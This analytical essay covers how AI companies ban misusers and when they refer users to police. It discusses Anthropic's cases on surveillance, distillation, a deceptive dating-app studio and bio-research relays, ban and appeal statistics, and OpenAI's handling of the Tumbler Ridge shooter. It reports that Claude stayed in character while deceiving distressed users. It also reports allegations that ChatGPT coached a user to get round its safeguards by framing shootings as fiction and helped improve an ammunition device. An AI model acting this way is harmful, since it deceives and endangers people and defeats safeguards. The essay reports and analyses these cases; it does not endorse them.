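An organisation-wide ban therefore needs evidence that the organisation itself is responsible, or at least that its managers know about the misuse and have not stopped it. The number of bad requests does not establish this, because one employee in a company of 300 could send a thousand fraudulent prompts while the other 299 do nothing wrong. By contrast, an operator may register dozens of organisations that exist only to hold accounts, and closing one of those harms nobody else.

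Some bans come too late to stop the harm. Anthropic closed the account of a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform and who it believed was working with Mali's state intelligence service. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the platform monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The platform ran on the operators' own computers with other AI models, so it kept working without Claude.

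### Replies to the distillation claims

According to 林, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September allegations, and DeepSeek did not answer a query sent outside office hours. Alibaba had not answered a June request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who attributed the claims to anxiety about losing technological dominance. Tian also said that distillation is common throughout the industry, which is true but does not address whether Alibaba used fraudulent accounts.

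China's government has been firmer. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said American officials' accusations of large-scale distillation have no basis in fact or law. But the ministry was answering the US government, before Anthropic published its evidence. In an earlier statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated that statement.

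Two government actions suggest that officials took the accusations seriously. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) describes an advisory that US agencies issued on 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report. The advisory may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports, citing sources, that China's internet regulator is investigating whether the two companies sent sensitive user data to Claude. The regulator is concerned about the companies' own customers, whose data would have left the country if Anthropic is right.

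### Deception that no single chat revealed

In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles that users saw were characters played by Claude. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages. Users got a limited number of messages and matches and paid for more.

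The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion or role-play app. No exchange showed the deception or the charges, and a man flirting with an invented woman might have known he was talking to software. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude noted possible harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including when users mentioned serious illness or acute distress.

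Recognising the fraud required comparing the chats with the way the studio sold its apps. Anthropic was well placed to do this because the studio had also used Claude to build the apps. Refusing all romantic role-play would have stopped the characters, but it would also have affected apps that tell customers they are talking to an AI.

Anthropic banned the accounts and organisations it attributed to the studio, including accounts that employees held directly. The case for an organisation-wide ban is fairly strong, because deceiving customers was the purpose of the apps, not one dishonest employee's project. Anthropic also informed other AI companies whose models the studio had used to suggest replies and produce pictures. If the studio had only been banned from Claude, it could have run the characters on another model.

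### Many researchers behind one account

In two of Anthropic's biology cases, services relayed requests from scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The company does not allege that the scientists meant to cause harm, and it withheld their names and institutions.

In May 2026 a classifier blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Similar research can help scientists develop vaccines. The immediate danger had passed once the exchanges were blocked, but Anthropic investigated because of the subject and the military connection. It found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers at civilian and military institutions.

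Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and governments. The platform's operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform again with subscriptions under new identities. The researchers also continued to reach Claude through partner companies under zero data retention.

In a separate case, someone used Claude to draft a grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The application proposed deleting a gene to weaken a virus, and Anthropic's classifier did not block it. The account belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The customer who drafted the application spent about an hour on it.

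A risk score for this account would have combined the conduct of more than a dozen people. If one customer asked about viruses and another about avoiding sanctions, the account might have looked like one dangerous user with both interests. Telling users apart is harder here than with the shared household connections in *Cox*, where the provider at least knew which home it was serving. Anthropic did have better evidence about the reseller, whose logins came through proxies shared with a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. That evidence could justify closing the account without showing that any customer was dangerous.

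In two cases involving toxins, Anthropic banned the researchers on a similarly simple ground, that they were using Claude from unsupported regions. Its classifier had mostly allowed the work by design, because the same research might produce either painkillers or poisons. With a location rule, a provider doesn't have to guess a scientist's intentions, but the rule also excludes harmless researchers. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

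Anthropic concluded that it should offer its most powerful biological capabilities only to users whose legitimacy it has checked, and that it should keep enough data to identify misuse. This would work somewhat like the registration of pharmacies that buy controlled drugs. Legitimate laboratories would have to identify themselves in advance, but Anthropic would no longer need to rely on a classifier to infer from a grant application whether the applicants were trustworthy.

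### Bans, appeals and overturned bans

Anthropic (2025) published its ban figures for the second half of 2024 in February 2025, and has since released figures for three more half-years.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
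| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The distillation campaigns explain little of the jump in 2026. The accounts Anthropic counted in its February and June disclosures come to about 49,000, less than half of one per cent of the 11.4 million. The earlier figures may also not be fully comparable with the later ones. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) described bans as a response to violations of its usage policy, but by January 2026 it was also listing breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. Anthropic may only have described more fully what it had always counted, or it may have started counting more kinds of bans.

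The success rate of appeals more than tripled in the latest period, while the number of appeals per ban hardly changed. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to restore accounts, but it is impossible to tell which from the totals.

The 10.6% does not measure how often Anthropic bans accounts by mistake, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. Someone who loses years of work has a strong reason to appeal, while a proxy operator with thousands of disposable accounts can open another. Mistakes are therefore probably more common among appeals than among bans in general. But a wrongly banned customer might not appeal, and a reviewer might reject a good appeal. Reviewers may also restore an account because its owner has supplied new evidence, such as proof of identity, even if the ban was reasonable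 at the time.

The number of accounts wrongly banned in the first half of 2026 could range from 42,000, if the only mistakes were the bans Anthropic overturned, to about 1.2 million, if 10.6% of all bans were wrong. Anthropic could narrow this range by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans, whether or not anyone had appealed. If they checked 2,000 and found that 5% were mistaken, the margin of error from chance would be about one percentage point. Separate results for individual customers, businesses and suspected proxy accounts would be useful to publish, because a low overall error rate could hide frequent mistakes about real people among millions of disposable accounts.

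### Returning users and other providers

OpenAI and Google deal with the same kinds of networks. OpenAI has drawn attention to distillation since early 2025, and Google published a report on it in 2026. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that targeted the reasoning of its Gemini models. It said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. This type of defence can work before investigators know who sent the prompts.

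When OpenAI bans a user, it may also close that person's other accounts. Google's published process for developers who misuse the Gemini API is more gradual. Google first contacts the developer, then moves to temporary limits and suspension, and closes the account permanently only as a last resort. A temporary suspension suits a developer who has made a mistake, because it lets them return legitimately, but it is much less useful against someone who can quickly return under another name. Anthropic continues to ban new accounts that it connects with the research platform, so it has to keep enough information about the operator to recognise him.

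Effective enforcement by one company can also send misusers to another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's staff gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, then turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker. Companies can reduce this problem by warning one another, as Anthropic did in the dating-app and chikungunya cases. But if a company blames the wrong person or business, that person or business could lose access to several providers at once, and an appeal to the first might not correct the others' records.

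## The Tumbler Ridge account and the threshold for telling police

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over conversations about gun violence and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia: her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, and six people at the local secondary school. She then killed herself. The B.C. government (2026) counted 27 people wounded.

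eBay and YouTube could say that they did not know which listings or videos were illegal. OpenAI knew exactly which account had worried it, and its staff had reviewed the conversations. The dispute is about whether that knowledge obliged the company to do more than close the account.

### The June 2025 ban

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting. An automated system had detected the account, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI closed the account. But it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for telling the police.

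Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. It then passed the account to the police. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting police to the first account, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*.

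Less is certain about what she wrote and how ChatGPT replied. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two later Mother Jones articles. According to the first, ChatGPT advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. According to the second, which quoted unnamed sources, ChatGPT called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later suggested ways to make the device work better.

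The public may soon be able to check some of this. On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. Messages sent after June 2025 may show whether ChatGPT contributed to the attack, but they cannot show what OpenAI's reviewers knew when they closed the first account.

### Who decided against a referral

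The Wall Street Journal reported shortly after the attack that some members of OpenAI's safety team had urged the company to alert the authorities. Mother Jones repeats this report. OpenAI has confirmed that it banned the account and decided not to refer it to police.

The victims' lawsuits go further, alleging that OpenAI's investigators, as a team, found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Thirty complaints filed on 2 September also allege that the company's global affairs team, which is led by Chris Lehane and handles public relations and politics, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and Altman approved it, but only "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it without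 direct knowledge.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision. He said the investigators report to him and that politics and public relations play no part. In the quoted remarks, he did not say whether any investigator recommended a referral, so the Journal's report and his denial could both be true.

This dispute affects the legal case as well as OpenAI's reputation. If trained investigators concluded that the threat was credible, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI actually knew of the danger. If a few employees were worried and others disagreed, the plaintiffs would probably have to show constructive knowledge, meaning that a reasonable company would have recognised the danger.

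### Breaking the rules and posing a danger

A reviewer deciding on a ban can usually tell from the chat whether the user broke OpenAI's rules. Deciding on a police referral is different because the reviewer has to predict whether the user will hurt someone, which would happen outside the chat.

OpenAI could be right to ban a user without having enough evidence to call the police. A teenager who asks for a bomb recipe on a dare, for example, has broken the rules but probably poses little danger. The police may also need to know about someone who may have broken no rule, such as a man who confides that he has bought a gun and is afraid of what he might do to his former wife. Still, a ban for violence means a person has looked at the account and taken it seriously, which is a good reason to examine the danger more thoroughly.

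### How OpenAI changed its threshold

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI published a description of its referral policy, which Al-Sibai quoted in Futurism. OpenAI's current policy dates from April 2026.

| Date | What reviewers look for | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | "Credible and imminent planning" | Referral to police |
| August 2025 | "An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | OpenAI "may refer" the case |
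| April 2026 | "An imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | OpenAI will "notify law enforcement" |

The most important change is that the criteria now focus more on risk than on evidence of planning. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made them more flexible because a user may pose an imminent danger without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She said that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to police if it discovered the account today.

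This is a significant concession about the old criteria, although a dangerous account is easier to recognise after a massacre. It also suggests a safeguard that O'Leary's letter does not mention, which is to apply the new criteria to accounts already banned for violence. OpenAI had begun revising its criteria "several months" before the letter, so the new ones may have been in use before the shooting. Checking old bans would take far less work than searching everyone's conversations, provided the company had kept the records.

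The word "imminent" has remained in every version of the rule, but it fits this case badly. Van Rootselaar attacked the school eight months after the ban. If "imminent" means within days, a reviewer could have applied the rule correctly in June 2025 and still missed a real danger. A rule based on how serious and specific the user's intentions were would better suit attacks planned over months.

OpenAI has a different policy for people who may harm themselves. According to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, ChatGPT directs them to professional help and OpenAI does not contact the police. This respects their privacy and avoids sending armed officers to someone in distress. But a person can be both suicidal and homicidal, as Van Rootselaar evidently was by February, so reviewers cannot assume that a user who seems suicidal is a danger only to themselves.

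*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. In the first half of that year, OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Unlike an illegal image, which is itself evidence of a crime, a violent conversation is often neither a crime nor a reliable sign of one.

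The 200 referrals do not show whether the new threshold works. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. The report would be most useful if it included what police found when they followed up, such as how many users had access to a weapon or had taken steps towards an attack. Those findings would still not show how many dangerous users OpenAI had decided not to refer.

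### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in April 2026. In September, 30 new plaintiffs joined the litigation. They were students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school. The province of British Columbia filed its own suit later that month. The suits allege negligence, and the families' complaints also allege product liability and aiding and abetting, among other claims.

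Aiding and abetting looks like the weakest of these theories. Under *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the plaintiffs would have to show culpable participation in the attack, but OpenAI had banned the attacker. ChatGPT's alleged advice about the ammunition device gives them a better argument than the *Taamneh* plaintiffs had, but it is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted her to succeed.

The product liability claim depends less on what OpenAI knew about one user. According to Mother Jones, a lawsuit on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter severely injured, alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to engage with people about violence and that this deepened the shooter's fixation. To win, her lawyers would have to prove that the design was defective and that it contributed to the attack. Corley called ChatGPT's responses to a self-identified minor with mental health problems a central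 issue in the cases.

Negligence is the legal theory most closely tied to the June 2025 decision. In a separate claim in British Columbia's Supreme Court, Gebala's family alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of "long-range planning of a mass casualty event", according to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*. If the family can prove this, OpenAI knew much more than the general fact that some of its users were dangerous. But if the planning was long-range, that also helps explain how OpenAI could have read the same chats and decided that an attack was not imminent.

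Knowing about a threat is not enough to make a company liable for negligence, because American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. The plaintiffs must show that an exception applies or that OpenAI helped cause the harm. They must also show that a referral to the police would probably have made a difference. British Columbia alleges in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Whether a call would have prevented it depends on what the police already knew about the attacker, whether they could have removed any guns, and what help she would then have received.

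OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases so that they can be heard in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the shooting involves local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. This is a reasonable point about where the witnesses and records are, but OpenAI's staff made the disputed decision, and the company's headquarters are in California. The choice of court could also affect which law governs the claims.

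Corley's December ruling is about secrecy and does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI had argued for keeping the logs sealed, citing the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts disclosing users' electronic communications. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

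### Therapists and the duty to protect

The Gebala lawsuit relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) to argue that OpenAI had a duty to act. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, then released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior ordered no further action. No one warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

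The California Supreme Court held that her parents could sue the therapists. A therapist must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if he "determines, or pursuant to the standards of his profession should determine", that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the facts, he may have to warn the victim, call the police or take other steps.

The judges disagreed about how much a therapist had to know. Justice Mosk accepted liability only because the therapists had themselves allegedly predicted the violence. He objected to the words "should determine" because he doubted that psychiatry had reliable standards for predicting violence. Justice Clark dissented, warning that patients would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts if therapists might disclose them. Both objections apply to chatbots, perhaps with more force. Providers have less experience than psychiatrists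 in judging dangerousness, and a chatbot user may be talking about violence because no other person is listening.

California later narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a boy in custody had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood if released. The county released him, and he did. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. In 1985 the state legislature limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. So it could matter a great deal whether Van Rootselaar mentioned a person or a school before the ban.

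Canada's Supreme Court took a broader view of potential victims in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). It let a psychiatrist disclose an accused man's plan to kill sex workers in a Vancouver neighbourhood. The man had described the plan in an interview arranged by his lawyer, which would normally have stayed confidential. The Court required a clear risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group, and imminent danger, but said the danger could be urgent even if the violence was some time away. That reading of "imminent" would fit a school attack better than a reading limited to the next few days. However, the case concerned permission to disclose and did not establish that an AI company must disclose.

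The comparison with therapists is strongest after OpenAI's staff have reviewed an account. By then OpenAI, much like a therapist, knows what someone has said in private, has assessed the danger, and can tell the police. The comparison is weakest for the hundreds of millions of users whose conversations no employee has read. If the duty covered everything a company "should" have noticed in those conversations, it could become a duty to search them all.

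The plaintiffs also have to show that OpenAI had a special relationship with the shooter, like a therapist's with a patient. They argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising psychology without a licence, and cite Altman's remark that young people use it "as a therapist, a life coach". The remark shows OpenAI knew people confided in its product, but diary makers know this about their products too, and they have no duty to report what people write. The better argument is that OpenAI designed a product that responds to what people confide and has staff who investigate some of it.

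Even then, a therapist has far better options. Moore could have questioned Poddar, arranged another appointment or sought his admission to hospital. OpenAI's reviewers had a written record but could not examine its author. After banning her, they could also no longer see what she wrote on that account, much as a therapist would lose contact with a patient by cancelling future appointments after a threat.

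*Tarasoff* also gives reason to doubt that one phone call would have been enough, since Moore did contact the police and they let Poddar go. A provider's report has to reach people who can assess it properly, and it should include the relevant conversations as well as a general warning.

### Canadian promises and proposals

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting two weeks after the shooting. OpenAI then promised, in O'Leary's letter, to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, work with the government on its referral criteria, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds of its automated detectors. These commitments are voluntary, so the company still decides when to call the police.

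The B.C. government (2026) asked the federal government to set standards for all AI companies in Canada, with "clear reporting thresholds" for serious safety concerns and credible risks. In a related objection, Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told NPR that the only people examining AI companies' safety systems are people who profit from those companies.

The federal government introduced an online safety bill, C-34, on 10 June 2026. Karadeglija's *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots* (2026) reports that it would create a regulator. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that it would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. A crisis protocol could range from displaying a helpline number to phoning the police. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié,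 founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, said the bill's effectiveness would depend on how officials worked out the details. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

The province has also complained about OpenAI's conduct after the attack. Sharma said the company refused to give the provincial government the shooter's chat history, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. OpenAI's data request policy (2026) allows it to give user data to governments only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. That restriction makes sense when an official is merely curious about someone, but after a massacre it can keep the public from learning how the company handled a warning.

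### The case for telling police sooner

A police referral is most useful when the police know things that the provider does not. OpenAI might see only a worrying chat about a school, while the police may have a complaint from a classmate, a record of earlier visits to the house and a list of registered guns. If OpenAI waits until the chat alone proves that an attack is imminent, it delays the police for evidence they may not need.

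The potential harm is also extreme and irreversible. Experts in threat assessment, who try to identify and help people at risk of committing violence, told Mother Jones about dangerous users who were stopped before anyone was hurt. These cases show that early intervention can work, but not how often it fails or how many harmless people receive a visit.

Mass killings are so rare that even a good detector would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 1% of the users OpenAI referred to the police under a looser rule would otherwise have carried out a mass killing, and that the police prevented a quarter of those attacks. OpenAI would have to refer 400 people to prevent one massacre, and many people would consider that worthwhile. If only one referred user in 100,000 was a future killer, preventing one massacre would take 400,000 referrals. If one police visit in 50,000 then ended in a death,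 eight people would die, the same number Van Rootselaar killed.

Nobody has published the real figures. People who want a lower threshold tend to imagine something close to the first case, while opponents tend to imagine something close to the second. OpenAI could narrow the disagreement by tracking the outcomes of its referrals and publishing them with personal details removed.

### False alarms and people who stop seeking help

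A mistaken referral can do lasting damage even if no one is physically hurt. In 2022 The New York Times described a father who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture as child abuse, and Google reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. A mistaken report of a planned shooting could be more dangerous because officers may arrive expecting an armed person.

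The risk also varies by country. ChatGPT has users worldwide, and some police forces treat political dissent as a threat of violence. A threshold reasonable for reports to the RCMP might be dangerous for reports to a government that tortures prisoners.

A lower threshold would also mean that staff had to read more private conversations before deciding whom to report. American privacy law may limit what a company can report. The Stored Communications Act, if it applies to ChatGPT, lets a provider disclose messages to the authorities when it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. This exception would have allowed OpenAI to call the police in June 2025 if it had believed there was such an emergency. The exception would give less protection to a company that reported people because they might become dangerous later.

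Al-Sibai reported that users reacted angrily in 2025 when they learned that OpenAI might send their conversations to the police. Some may switch to another chatbot, and others may stop talking about violent thoughts at all, including people who would have accepted advice to see a doctor or give their guns to a relative.

Some evidence suggests that such a reaction can lead to deaths. In *Doing Their Duty*, the economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared homicide rates in American states before and after they required therapists to warn potential victims. He estimated that this requirement increased homicides by 5%, possibly because patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided dangerous patients. Homicide rates change for many reasons, so one comparison between states cannot settle the question, and a chatbot is not a substitute for therapy. But his result is a good reason not to assume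 that more reporting always saves lives.

These objections are strongest against automatic reports and rules that require every mention of violence to be reported to the police. They are weaker once trained reviewers have read an account and several of them consider the threat credible. By then the company has already intruded on the user's privacy. It could ask an independent threat-assessment specialist to review the case before calling the police, or refer it to a specialist unit that can start by gathering information rather than sending officers to the user's door.

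### What happens after a ban

Banning Van Rootselaar's account did not stop her from using ChatGPT or carrying out an attack. The Gebala lawsuit alleges that OpenAI made it easy for her to return. It cites a help page that told people with deactivated accounts how to register again "immediately" with another email address or a sub-address, which is a variation on an existing address that delivers to the same inbox. That advice suits someone who closed an account by accident, but it undermines a ban for violence.

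Better detection of returning users would help, though a determined person can use a friend's account or another company's model. A ban does some good against a spammer if it makes spamming slower and more expensive, but losing access to a chatbot may make no difference to someone planning a murder. A ban can also leave the company with less information about that person. Investigators sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspicious account open for the same reason.

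Leaving a dangerous user's account open is also risky, because ChatGPT might keep helping them. OpenAI's newer measures fall between these extremes. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July 2026, when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence, it has alerted any parent whose account is linked to it. The alert may reach someone who can talk to the teenager or lock away a gun without involving the police. But this requires a parent who has linked the accounts, is able to help, and is not in danger themselves.
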